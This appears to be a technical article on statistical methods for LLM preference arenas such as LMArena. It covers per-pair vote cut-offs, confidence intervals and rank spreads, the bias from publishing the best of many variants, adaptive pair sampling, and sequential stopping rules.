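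Organisers of small studies can avoid filtering by collecting enough votes for every pair. *WorldJen* (2026) compares six video generators using 2,696 votes, about 180 for each of the 15 pairs. It uses only 50 prompts, so each pair of videos received between three and four votes on average. If votes on the same two videos have a correlation of 0.4, the 180 votes provide about as much information as 90 independent ones. This approach would be much harder with 50 models, which would need 220,500 votes to reach 180 per pair.

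### Which models and pairs a filter removes

A filter on pair counts favours models that the site shows often. In the earlier example with 60 models and LMArena's sampling weights of May 2025, a pair of new models would reach 200 votes after about 40,000 votes across the site. A pair from the top ten would need about 110,000, and a pair of ordinary models about a million. Applying a 200-vote minimum after 200,000 total votes would therefore keep pairs of new models and pairs from the top ten but remove every pair of ordinary models.

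The filter also favours models that were online together. If Arena retired one model before adding another, the two can't belong to the same clique, so the filtered ranking covers a single generation of models. The 140K release spans only about four months, which helps explain why 46 of its 53 models remained after filtering.

In some arenas, a minimum vote count per pair would remove almost all comparisons of one kind because of how the arena chooses pairs. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), which collects votes inside ordinary apps, began to favour battles between models close in rank once its early rankings had settled. A minimum per pair would mostly keep those battles and discard the ones between distant models. The ranking would then depend on long chains of comparisons, in which errors accumulate.

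Removing pairs also wastes votes. If Arena's votes in January 2024 had been spread evenly, each pair would have had 199, and a minimum of 200 would have discarded all 1,225 pairs. Yet a Bradley-Terry fit to those votes would have estimated every rating gap with a standard error of about 5 points. Arena itself keeps battles against models it no longer lists, because they still help to measure the listed ones.

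A minimum vote count per pair is reasonable when the analysis is about individual pairs, as in a search for cycles or a test of whether one score per model fits. For a ranking, it discards useful votes and changes which models appear. Lee instead recommends publishing the smallest gap each comparison could have detected and labeling those with too few votes as underpowered, rather than treating them as evidence that the models are equal.

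### Cut-offs on interval width

An arena could require a fixed margin of error instead of a fixed number of votes. Against evenly matched opponents, a margin of 20 points takes about 1,160 votes and a margin of 10 takes about 4,600. The advantage is that the required number of votes rises when each vote carries less information. If a model wins 90% of its battles, 1,000 votes give a margin of about 36 points, compared with 22 against evenly matched opponents, and reducing the margin to 22 takes about 2,800 votes.

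The width rule would also have required more votes after Arena changed its method in July 2025. Arena introduced an improved form of reweighting and reported that confidence intervals became wider, which produced more ties in the ranking, especially on leaderboards with few votes per model, such as vision. A minimum of 1,000 votes gives less precision after such a change.

But a fixed width ignores the distance between models, just as a fixed count does. The 38 models on the *SciArena* leaderboard span 322 points, so neighbours are less than 9 points apart on average. Reducing the margin on a lead to that size would take about 12,000 votes per model, or over 230,000 in total, but the arena had collected only 20,832. Even at the top, OpenAI's o3 leads Claude Opus 4.1 by 25 points, which is less than the margin of about 42. For the models at opposite ends of the table, a few dozen votes each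 would be enough to show which is better.

LMArena's rule of May 2025 compared a model's confidence interval with its distance from neighbouring models. Such a rule still needs a maximum number of votes, such as 3,000, because two equally good models may never separate. An operator who checks the interval repeatedly also needs stricter tests, since each check is another chance to see a lead that isn't real.

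A width rule also depends on an accurate interval, and many votes from a few people can make the interval much too narrow. *CoArena* therefore publishes no interval unless there are more judges than agents. Its worked example has five agents and 211 votes. If 211 people cast one vote each, the leading agent's score has a margin of about 67 points. If three people cast all 211 votes, the site would give no margin, even though every agent has more than twice the required 30 battles.

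## Confidence intervals and the range of ranks they allow

A model's rank depends on its own score and every other model's score, and every score has some error. Arena calculates a confidence interval for each score and then works out which ranks the intervals allow.

### How arenas calculate score intervals

The bootstrap simulates collecting the votes again. A computer draws votes at random from the recorded ones, putting each back before drawing the next, until it has a new set as large as the original. It refits the scores to the new set, then repeats the whole process many times. The variation in each model's refitted scores estimates the error in its original score.

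The "sandwich" formula gives an answer in one calculation. For a single pair of models, it is

variance of the score difference = B / H²

where H is the information in the votes, n p(1 − p), and B is the sum of the squared differences between each vote and the win rate that the scores predict. With many models, H and B become tables of numbers and the formula becomes H⁻¹BH⁻¹, with B sandwiched between two copies of H⁻¹. If every vote is a win or a loss and the Bradley-Terry model holds, B is about equal to H, and the formula reduces to the usual 1/H.

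Ties can make B smaller than H. Suppose two equal models have 100 votes, including 20 ties. H is 25, but B is only 20 because each tie matches the predicted 50% exactly and adds nothing to it. The standard error is therefore 31 Arena points, instead of the 35 that H alone would give. The formula also accounts for reweighting, because H uses the weights and B uses their squares.

Chiang and colleagues compared bootstrap and sandwich intervals by replaying 213,576 Arena votes. The two were often indistinguishable, but the researchers chose the sandwich intervals because they were wider but more stable with few votes and slightly narrower with many. In simulations where votes followed the Bradley-Terry model, the sandwich intervals contained the true scores about as often as intended. Even so, Arena's older public code used the bootstrap. LMArena replaced it with a closed-form calculation in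 Arena-Rank, which helped make the new code more than 30 times faster.

Both methods measure only the error from having a limited number of votes. In their basic form, they treat votes as independent. They also can't detect a change in voters or prompts, or a bias that all voters share.

The width of an interval also depends on how the analyst anchors the scale. If model A's score is fixed at 1000, A has no interval, and its error becomes part of every other model's interval. With many equally well-measured models, those intervals are about 41% wider than if the average score were fixed. The standard error of the gap between any two models' scores is the same either way, which is one reason to compare models by that gap.

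### Arena's rank-spread rule

In November 2025, LMArena began to list models strictly by score and to show a rank spread beside each one:

best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit

worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

Until then, the leaderboard had shown only the best rank that each model's confidence interval allowed. Chiang and colleagues had designed that rule to avoid ranking any model too low, but it did nothing to avoid ranking one too high. It also favoured models with few votes, because their intervals are wider and reach further up the table, so fewer models lie entirely above them.

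The table below applies both rules to the ten models in LMArena's Arena-Rank example, using votes from the 140K release. It treats the ten as a complete leaderboard. The last column uses a stricter method explained later.

| Model | Score | 95% margin | Old rank | Rank spread | Spread with all pairs tested together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1124.1 | 6.5 | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 | 1097.9 | 15.9 | 2 | 2–6 | 1–8 |
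| grok-4-0709 | 1093.3 | 14.9 | 2 | 2–8 | 2–9 |
| o3-2025-04-16 | 1079.4 | 6.5 | 2 | 2–9 | 2–9 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest-20250326 | 1078.1 | 6.8 | 2 | 2–9 | 2–9 |
| gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 | 1074.8 | 10.3 | 2 | 2–10 | 2–10 |
| deepseek-r1-0528 | 1074.5 | 7.3 | 3 | 3–10 | 2–10 |
| grok-3-preview-02-24 | 1071.3 | 7.6 | 3 | 3–10 | 2–10 |
| llama-4-maverick-03-26-experimental | 1067.2 | 7.8 | 4 | 4–10 | 3–10 |
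| gemini-2.5-flash | 1061.3 | 6.0 | 6 | 6–10 | 6–10 |

The confidence interval for grok-4-0709 runs from 1078.4 to 1108.2. Only gemini-2.5-pro has an interval entirely above that range, so the best rank grok-4-0709 could hold is 2. Seven models, including gemini-2.5-pro, have upper limits above 1078.4, so its worst possible rank is 8.

Under the old rule, five models would have shared second place. One of them, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, scored only 0.3 points more than deepseek-r1-0528, which would have been third. The preview model would have ranked higher mainly because its score was less certain.

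A 2026 Arena leaderboard has a clearer example. An OpenAI model with 33,159 votes scores 1500 and has a rank spread of 12 to 31. A Moonshot model with 2,974 votes scores 1499 and has a rank spread of 9 to 48. The old rule would have put the Moonshot model 9th and the OpenAI model 12th. The new list puts the OpenAI model 23rd and the Moonshot model 24th.

### Overlapping intervals do not prove a tie

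The intervals of gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 and o3 overlap by about 4 points, but the first model leads by 18.5. To test the lead, an analyst needs the standard error of the gap. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, their variances add:

√(65.7 + 11.1) = 8.8 points

The lead is about 2.1 standard errors, enough to pass an ordinary 95% test. The figure is approximate because the fit estimates all the scores together, so their errors can be correlated, and the printed table leaves out the covariances.

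Two confidence intervals can overlap even when the scores differ significantly, because the overlap rule adds their margins of error, as if one score were at its upper limit while the other was at its lower limit. When the two margins are equal, the intervals separate only once the gap between the scores reaches 2.77 standard errors of the difference, compared with 1.96 for a direct test of the difference. In the ten-model table, 28 of the 45 pairs have overlapping intervals, but a direct test would find a significant difference in 11 of those 28.

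LMArena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. By that definition, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 (2–6) ties with gemini-2.5-flash (6–10), because both spreads include sixth place. Yet a gap of 15 points separates their score intervals, and their scores differ by 4.2 standard errors. Overlapping rank spreads therefore don't mean that two models could be equally good.

### What it takes to be sure of a whole ranking

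If each of 50 models has a 95% confidence interval, an average of 2.5 intervals would miss the model's true score. If the errors were independent, all 50 intervals would contain the true scores only 8% of the time. Since a model's rank depends on every model's score, a 95% guarantee for the whole ranking requires simultaneous intervals, which all contain the true scores 95% of the time.

Simultaneous intervals are wider than individual ones. For 50 scores, the Bonferroni correction multiplies each standard error by 3.29 instead of 1.96, which makes the intervals 1.7 times as wide. Restoring the original width takes 2.8 times as many votes.

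Chiang and colleagues used a chi-square region, which limits the combined error of all the scores. For 50 models, it implies an interval for each score that extends about 8.1 standard errors either way, or 4.2 times the ordinary width. These intervals are much wider than necessary, which helps explain why they contained the reference scores every time in the replay. The paper published both the ordinary and the corrected intervals and noted that guaranteeing a correct ranking requires the corrected ones.

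The intervals in the ten-model table have no such correction. The overlap rule is strict enough to make up for this only when there are about five or fewer equally precise models. Among 50 equally good models, it would still wrongly separate about seven of the 1,225 pairs.

Testing the gaps between models directly is more efficient. Sargent and colleagues estimate how the errors in all the scores vary together and simulate many sets of errors from that estimate. In each set, they record the largest error in any gap, relative to that gap's standard error. They then use the 95th percentile of these largest errors in place of 1.96 in the interval for every gap. This multiplier is about 4.0 for 50 models with equally precise scores.

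A model's best possible rank is then 1 plus the number of models shown to be better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse. With 95% probability, all of these ranges are correct at once. The same tests can show that a model is in the top five, for example, even if its exact rank is uncertain.

The last column of the table uses a simpler version of this approach, which omits covariances and applies a Bonferroni multiplier of 3.26 for the 45 pairs. Even first place becomes uncertain, because gemini-2.5-pro leads gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 by 3.0 standard errors, below the 3.26 required. Holm's step-by-step correction, which *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) uses to build rank ranges for benchmark scores, gives the same results here.

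A reader interested in a single model needs only nine comparisons, which lowers the multiplier to 2.77. With that multiplier, gemini-2.5-pro would rank first outright, and grok-4-0709 would rank between 2 and 8. But the lower multiplier applies only if the reader picked the model before seeing the results.

### Wide spreads where votes are thin or scores are close

Leaderboards for single subjects have fewer votes and therefore wider ranges of possible ranks. In October 2026, according to Sargent and colleagues, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29. The top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. A reader could not tell which model was best at mathematics, or even whether the listed leader was in the top 20.

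A model's range of possible ranks also depends on how many other models have similar scores. On Arena's 2026 leaderboard, the leader and the Moonshot model in 24th place both have margins of 13 points. The leader has three possible ranks because few models score close to it, while the Moonshot model has 40.

A model's rank may be uncertain even after many votes. An OpenAI model in 42nd place has 49,113 votes and a margin of only 5 points, but its rank could be anywhere from 25th to 53rd. Nineteen models score between 1480 and 1489, so a change of a few points can move it many places. For a user choosing among those models, the score gap is more informative than the rank.

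### Ranks for particular kinds of prompts

In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) calculate ranks for a given type of prompt. They give each model a baseline score plus an adjustment for each feature of the prompt, such as its length or whether it involves code. They estimate these scores and adjustments from all the votes together, test the gaps between models for the chosen type of prompt, and convert the results into a range of ranks for each model.

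They applied this to ten models in the 140K release, using Arena's ten prompt tags and leaving out ties. For prompts with only the mathematics tag, Qwen-Max ranked first with a range of 1 to 7, and six of the ten models could have been first. For prompts with only the "specificity" tag, Grok-4 ranked first, and its range included no other rank. Combining tags changed the order. Qwen-Max ranked second for complex coding, with a range of 1 to 3, but ninth for creative work, with a range of 4 to 10.

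Each of these ranges is guaranteed at the 95% level for one model and one type of prompt. The ten single-tag rankings contain 100 ranges, so about five would be wrong on average. Grok-4's range, which allows only first place, is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if someone had chosen that model and tag in advance. The method also assumes that the effects of different tags can be added together.

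In a smaller Arena dataset, Avelar Menendez and colleagues ranked five older models at different prompt lengths, with ranges of possible ranks guaranteed to hold for all five at once. GPT-4-1106 was the clear leader for prompts of up to about 240 tokens. Beyond 1,127 tokens, every model could have held any rank. The method treats the effect of length as a straight line, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error for long prompts.

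Sharing information between tasks can also narrow the ranges. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses 81,150 votes on 30 models, divided into ten kinds of task. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair of models would have fewer than 19 per task. The method fits all the tasks together, assuming that a few common patterns explain how the models' scores differ across tasks. This gave substantially narrower ranges of ranks than fitting each task separately. The gain depends on that assumption, so a model with an unusual strength in one task could get a misleading score there.

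### Publishing the best of many variants

Ordinary intervals also ignore the luck involved when a developer tests many variants and publishes only the top scorer. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of τ, and each measured score has a standard error of s. On average, the top measured score exceeds the variants' average by

c × √(τ² + s²)

where c is 1.54 for 10 variants, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. The share due to luck is s² / (τ² + s²), and the rest is a real difference in quality.

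Singh and colleagues simulated this strategy and reported large gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of their results, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. Arena replied that the gain is only about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes.

The two estimates measure different things. Arena simulated identical variants, so τ was zero and the entire gain was luck. With 3,000 votes, s is about 6.3 points, and the formula gives a gain of 14 points, or 12 if 30% of the votes are ties, both close to Arena's estimate.

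Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, √(τ² + s²) must be about 27 points. If each variant had 3,000 votes, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck, and the other 47 would come from finding a variant that voters really preferred.

Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on the variation the simulation's designers chose, and argues that benchmarks should, among other things, help developers find their best model. The objection is correct, and the formula supports Arena on the size of the luck. But Singh and colleagues also object to unequal access. In another of their simulations, a developer with a weaker family of models outranks a stronger competitor by testing many variants while the competitor submits only one. Fresh votes would not reverse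 that result if the chosen variant really is better than the competitor's entry.

Singh and colleagues also tested variants on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. With margins of about 21 points on each score, chance alone would separate identical copies by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap, about 2.2 standard errors, suggests a real difference, though one pair can't show how much variants usually differ.

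Even when luck adds only a few points to a score, it can make the published interval badly wrong. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and had 3,000 votes each, the top one would score about 13 points too high on average, and its 95% interval would lie entirely above its true score about half the time. With 50 variants, this would happen 72% of the time.

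The same problem affects any leaderboard, even if each developer submits only one model. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that among equally good models, those near the top have scores that are too high and those near the bottom too low. It proposes adjusting scores for this effect and reporting how likely each model is to hold each rank. In one example, the adjustment lowers a benchmark score by 0.9 percentage points, to 78.3%.

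To correct for private testing in this way, an analyst would need to know how many variants the developer tried and how they scored, but Arena publishes results only for publicly available models. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every variant's score and limiting each developer to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. With three equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, picking the highest scorer would add about 5 points on average through luck.

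## Choosing which pair to show next

An arena's operator chooses which two models each visitor sees, and the best choice depends on what the operator wants to learn. Ranking all the models requires a different distribution of votes across pairs than identifying the top few or placing one new model in the ranking.

### Five sampling designs

| Design | Question it answers best | Pairs it leaves with few votes |
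|---|---|---|
| Uniform over pairs | How any two models compare head to head | All of them, once there are many models |
| Uniform over models | The full order, if one score per model fits | Pairs outside each model's usual opponents |
| Every model against a fixed reference | How far each model is from the reference | Every pair without the reference |
| Extra weight for new models | Where one new model belongs | Pairs of older models |
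| Close rivals first | The order of neighbouring models | Pairs of models that are far apart |

If a site draws two online models at random, every online pair is equally likely, so sampling uniformly over models is the same as sampling uniformly over pairs. But when a model joins late, giving it as many total votes as the other models differs from giving each of its pairs as many votes as the other pairs. Suppose 49 equally strong models have 200 votes on each pair and a 50th joins. Matching the other pairs takes 200 votes against each of the 49 models, or 9,800 in total. Matching only the other models' totals takes about 9,600 votes against any opponents, such as 960 against each of ten models. With those ten opponents, the estimated gap between the new model and one it never met would have a standard error of 5.1 Arena points, compared with 4.9 if it had met every model equally. But 39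 of its pairs would have no votes, which matters if a single score per model may not fit every pair.

The star design described earlier, which compares every model with one fixed reference, works well only if the reference is suitable. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried each of 22 models as the reference on 750 prompts, with AI judges instead of people. When the reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, the resulting ranking ordered 5 of the 231 model pairs differently from the ranking based on all pairs. When it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, 21 pairs differed. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave no information about how the others compared. Models in the middle of the ranking made the best references, and those at the top and bottom made the worst.

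Giving new models extra sampling weight lets an arena rank them sooner. If one model joins 50 others under uniform sampling, it takes part in 3.9% of battles, so the site needs about 25,500 votes for that model to collect 1,000. With a sampling weight of 5, the model takes part in about 17% of battles, and the site needs about 5,900 votes. Pairs of older models still get 83% of the votes, so a single newcomer takes few votes from them, but several at once take more.

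None of the five designs is meant for finding the top few models. Giving the leaders extra votes works only once it is roughly clear which models they are, so the choice of pairs has to depend on earlier results.

### The adaptive rule of 2024

Adaptive sampling means choosing the next pair in the light of the votes already received. Chiang and colleagues proposed showing each pair in proportion to how much one more vote would shrink the confidence interval for its win rate:

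P(pair) is proportional to s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

Here n is the number of votes on the pair and s is the estimated standard deviation of a single vote. Chiang and colleagues estimate s from reweighted votes. The example below uses the simpler √(p(1 − p)), where p is the win rate.

Suppose the site can show only two pairs. A and B have split 25 votes evenly, and C and D have split 100 votes evenly, so s is 0.5 for both pairs.

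- A–B: 0.5/√25 − 0.5/√26 = 0.00194
- C–D: 0.5/√100 − 0.5/√101 = 0.00025

The chance of showing A–B next is 0.00194 / (0.00194 + 0.00025), or 89%. If A–B is shown, its vote count rises to 26 and its chance of being shown again falls to about 88%.

In this simplified form, a pair's weight depends much more on its number of votes than on how evenly matched its models are. A pair with four times as many votes as another gets about an eighth of the weight. A pair with a 90% win rate still gets 60% of the weight of an evenly matched pair with the same number of votes, and in the long run it would end up with about 82% as many votes. The rule therefore comes close to giving every pair the same number of votes.

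To test the adaptive rule, Chiang and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to 213,576 Arena votes and simulated new votes from those scores. Estimating the table of win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 6,800 with random pairs, or 54% more. Estimating the scores to a precision of 0.3, or 52 Arena points, took 16,400 votes with the adaptive rule and 17,200 with random pairs, only 5% more.

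Scores gain almost nothing from the adaptive rule because their precision depends mainly on votes per model, which random sampling already spreads evenly. If 17,200 votes are spread at random over 50 models, each model gets about 688 votes, typically varying by 4%, and each pair gets about 14, typically varying by 27%. The adaptive rule evens out the votes per pair, which matters for a win rate that relies on its own pair's votes but has little effect on a score.

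The simulation is now mainly of historical interest, because Arena no longer chooses pairs this way.

### Placement matches and proximity sampling

*Inclusion Arena* uses one method to place a new model and another to choose its later opponents. In the placement matches, the new model first plays a fixed number of battles against the model in the middle of the ranking. If it wins more than it loses, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. The search stops when the win rate is close to 50% or when fewer than three models remain. The new model's first score comes from its win rate against its last opponent.

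With 49 ranked models and ten battles per round, the search takes five or six rounds, or 50 to 60 votes. But ten battles can easily mislead. A model with a true win rate of 60% against its opponent has a 17% chance of losing more battles than it wins, which sends the search the wrong way, and a 20% chance of an even split, which ends the search early. Even if the opponent's score is known exactly, ten votes leave a 95% margin of error of about 215 points. The result is accurate enough for choosing the next opponents but not for publication.

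After placement, proximity sampling shows only pairs whose scores differ by less than a threshold, because battles with a near-certain winner carry little information. Among those pairs, it favours the ones with few votes.

In a simulation of 100 models spread over 1,000 points, the best threshold made the total variance of the scores 37% lower than random pairs did with 10,000 votes, and 32% lower with a million. Total variance is a better target for a leaderboard than the width of each pair's interval. In a related simulation, scores were most accurate with a threshold of about 150 points. Narrower thresholds did worse because they linked distant models only through long chains of comparisons.

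Showing closely matched models saves more votes when scores are widely spread. If scores are spread evenly over 1,000 points, a vote on a random pair carries on average 53% as much information as a vote between equally rated models. If they are spread over 400 points, it carries 84%, so showing only close rivals could save about a sixth of the votes at most, even if restricting the pairs did not weaken the comparison graph.

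Proximity sampling gave a similar saving in a replay of 1,093,875 Arena votes on 129 models. With 66% of the votes, its scores were within 3.07 points of the full-data scores on average. The comparison method, which followed Arena's own mix of pairs, needed 75% to come within 3.00 points. But proximity sampling did worse than that mix at thresholds below about 250 points, well above the 150 that was best in the simulation. An operator can't know the right threshold in advance, and choosing one that is too narrow loses more than the method saves.

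*Inclusion Arena* also resampled its own votes and compared the variation in its scores with the variation under simulated random pairing. Of 15 models that had fewer battles under proximity sampling, 11 still had more stable scores. Some recently added models had less stable scores.

### Dropping models once their place is clear

*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) describes a method for finding the top ten models, the full order or any other division of the ranking. A model's score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In each round, every model still being tested meets one random opponent. Once a model's score is clearly above or below the relevant cut-off, the method records its place and stops testing it. The remaining votes go to models near the cut-off.

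Suppose 50 models have scores one percentage point apart, and the operator wants the top ten. Without adaptation, every model needs enough votes to resolve the one-point gap between the tenth and eleventh. The cost is proportional to 50 / 0.01², or 500,000. With adaptation, each model needs votes in proportion to 1 divided by the square of its own distance from the cut-off. Adding these up gives about 31,700, which is one-sixteenth as much. (Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, so only their ratio is meaningful.)

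Choosing pairs adaptively saves almost no votes when ranking all of the same 50 models in order. Every model is one point from a neighbour, so the method can't drop any of them early. Adaptation helps with a full ranking only when the gaps are uneven, because the method can then drop the well-separated models first.

Heckel and colleagues prove that no method can need far fewer votes than their active ranking method, as long as no win rate is close to 0 or 100%. Assuming the Bradley-Terry model would reduce the number of votes by at most a logarithmic factor. In their simulations with ten models, methods designed for Bradley-Terry needed fewer votes than active ranking only when some results were nearly certain. When they replaced some win rates with random numbers, those methods often picked the wrong winner, while active ranking remained reliable.

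The guarantee requires very wide safety margins. With 50 models and a 5% error rate, a model with 10,000 votes must be about 15 percentage points from the cut-off before the method drops it. Heckel and colleagues call their constants conservative and used smaller ones in their experiments, which would reduce the margin to about 3 points. On recorded LLM votes, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that active ranking used more votes than sorting and produced a worse ranking.

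Other adaptive designs have different goals. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) looks for models that no other model beats at coding, creative writing and every other ability at once. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* looks for the best model for each prompt, so the pair it chooses depends on the prompt.

### Sorting instead of comparing every pair

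If the better model always won, ranking models would be an ordinary sorting problem. Once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, nobody needs to compare A with C. Each comparison has two possible results, so m comparisons can distinguish at most 2^m orders. K models have K! possible orders, so a method that can find whichever one is correct needs at least log₂(K!) comparisons, which grows like K log K. For 50 models, the minimum is 215 comparisons, far fewer than the 1,225 possible pairs.

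Quicksort, a standard sorting method, comes close to the minimum number of comparisons. It picks one model at random, compares all the others with it, and divides them into a better group and a worse group. It repeats this within each group until every model has a place. This takes about 260 comparisons on average for 50 models and about 3,700 for 400 models, which form 79,800 pairs. If pairs are chosen at random, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of models, because only a direct comparison can settle the order of two models next to each other in the ranking, and a random draw rarely picks such a pair.

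Real votes are noisy, and one wrong result in Quicksort can put a model in the wrong half of the ranking. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, studied Quicksort with one vote per comparison, drawn from a Bradley-Terry model. They showed that if the average gap between neighbours is the same throughout the ranking, the average error in a model's rank stays bounded as the number of models, K, grows, and the largest error grows only with log K. Up to a constant factor, no method that shows each pair at most once can do better.

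One practical approach is to sort the models repeatedly until the votes run out, then discard the sorted orders and fit a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes. The sorting only determines which pairs are shown. It produces many votes between close rivals, but each new sort also includes some comparisons between models far apart in the ranking, which keep the comparison graph connected.

Maystre and Grossglauser tested this on 6,120 animated images ranked by how well they expressed happiness, using votes simulated by a model fitted to real ones. Mergesort, another standard sorting method, needed about half as many votes as random pairs to reach the same accuracy. On preferences for 100 kinds of sushi, a full sort took just under 1,000 comparisons. Once it was complete, sorting did as well as methods that calculate the most informative pair before every vote. Choosing 10,000 pairs took a fraction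 of a second with sorting and several hours with those methods.

Maystre and Grossglauser prove that repeated Quicksort ranks almost all of K items correctly with a number of votes that grows like K (log K)⁶, while random pairs need a number that grows at least as fast as K². Ignoring constants, Quicksort needs fewer votes only above about 24 million models. The experiments are therefore better evidence for an arena than this proof, although they used far more items than most arenas have models.

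Sorting reduces the number of pairs to compare, but each pair still needs as many votes. If 50 models span 400 points, neighbours in the ranking are about 8 points apart on average. Ordering two models that close would take more than 9,500 votes if only direct votes between them counted, and a complete sort has to compare all 49 neighbouring pairs. Fitting one score per model to all the votes reduces the number needed, but only if the Bradley-Terry model fits well.

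### Close pairs that never separate

The gap between two near-equal models may be too small to matter. Detecting a 1-point lead with 80% power takes about 950,000 votes. A site that always showed the closest pair could use most of its traffic to compare two models that no user would tell apart.

In Maystre and Grossglauser's experiments on the sushi data, always choosing the pair with the closest estimated scores worked at first, but the results got worse as votes accumulated because the method kept returning to a few difficult pairs. For the images, they tried a version that needed less computation, comparing each item with its two nearest neighbours. After a million votes, its ranking errors were more than five times as large as those from random pairs.

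Chiang and colleagues' rule avoids this problem because a pair's weight falls quickly as votes accumulate. At the same win rate, a pair with 10,000 votes gets a thousandth of the weight of a pair with 100. Another remedy is to decide in advance the smallest lead worth finding, and to stop favouring a pair once its interval excludes any larger lead.

### Intervals after adaptive choice

Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the number of votes doesn't depend on their results. Suppose a site gives every new model ten votes, and 90 more only if it wins at least half of the first ten. For models that truly win 50% of the time, the average recorded win rate would be 44%. It falls below 50% because models with an unlucky start get no more votes to correct their low win rate, while lucky ones get 90 more that pull theirs back towards 50%.

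Reweighting can still correct for uneven sampling if the site records each pair's chance at every vote and never lets it fall to zero, as always picking the closest pair would. Sargent and colleagues also require the chances to settle down over time. One way to keep every chance above a minimum is to combine two methods:

chance of a pair = m + (1 − M × m) × preferred chance

Here M is the number of pairs, m is the minimum chance, and the preferred chance comes from the site's adaptive rule. With 50 models and m = 1/2,450, half of the votes go to uniformly chosen pairs and half follow the rule. Each pair then gets, on average, at least four of the next 10,000 votes. A larger m makes reweighted scores more stable but leaves fewer votes for the preferred pairs.

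The same formula can also accommodate non-statistical aims. Sargent and colleagues note that a platform may show highly ranked models more often to keep its visitors satisfied, or show a model less often because its answers are expensive to generate. If such preferences determine the pairs for half of the votes and the rest are sampled uniformly, a model that appears only in the uniform half gets half as many votes as it would under fully uniform sampling. Without reweighting, the standard error of its score would be about 41% larger, provided that its opponents' scores are known precisely.

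## Rules for stopping while votes are still arriving

An arena's operator can check the results at any time as votes arrive each day, and few operators fix a vote count in advance and wait for it. An operator who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval for the win rate after every batch, and stops as soon as it excludes 50%, will announce false leads much more than 5% of the time.

### How repeated checking creates false leads

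If A and B are equally good, each check has a 5% chance of showing a false lead. Successive checks share most of their votes, but every new batch gives the win rate another chance to cross the threshold. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, tabulated how this raises the overall error rate in medical trials, and the figures apply equally well to votes checked at even intervals. The last column shows how many standard errors above 50% a win rate must be at each check to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

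| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false lead | Standard errors required at each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 2 | 8% | 2.18 |
| 5 | 14% | 2.41 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.67 |
| 100 | 37% | – |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |

With unlimited checks, a false lead is certain to appear eventually. If the operator stops at that moment, no later votes can correct it.

Repeated checking also makes errors more likely in whole rankings. *Rank Confidence Sequences* simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 benchmark questions. Standard 95% rank ranges contained an error in 3 to 4% of runs when the researchers checked the ranking once. When they checked it 200 times, 30 to 51% of runs had an error at some point, depending on the test.

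Pocock's remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and apply the stricter threshold at each one. With ten checks, the maximum number of votes needed for 80% power rises by about 30%, from 190 to about 250 at a 60% win rate, though many comparisons end sooner. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) used this method on benchmarks for models that read images, and stopping once the margin on a model's score fell to 2.5 points cut the evaluation cost by 80%. The method suits a study with a fixed schedule better than a public arena, because an operator who has used all ten checks can't add an eleventh without raising the error rate.

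### Evidence as a series of bets

An e-process needs no schedule. It is a running measure of evidence that an analyst can check after every vote. One can picture it as the money of a bettor who starts with one unit and bets on A before each vote. If E is the bettor's money, the update is

E after the vote = E before the vote × (1 + λ(y − ½))

Here y is 1 if A wins, 0 if A loses and ½ for a tie. The number λ, between 0 and 2, sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.4, a win for A multiplies the money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged.

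If A's true win rate is p, the average multiplier is 1 + λ(p − ½). When A is no better than B, this is at most 1, so the bettor can't expect to make a profit, whatever rule decides when to quit. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that E ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For α = 0.05, the threshold is 20. If a bettor who always quit at 20 units got there more than one time in 20, they would finish with more than one unit on average, which is impossible in a game with no expected profit.

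Nobody knows beforehand which model is better, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues run two bets, one on each model, and stop when either reaches 1/α. The table shows both bets over six votes with λ = 0.4.

| Vote | Result | Evidence that A is better | Evidence that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wins | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | A wins | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| 3 | B wins | 1.15 | 0.77 |
| 4 | A wins | 1.38 | 0.61 |
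| 5 | Tie | 1.38 | 0.61 |
| 6 | A wins | 1.66 | 0.49 |

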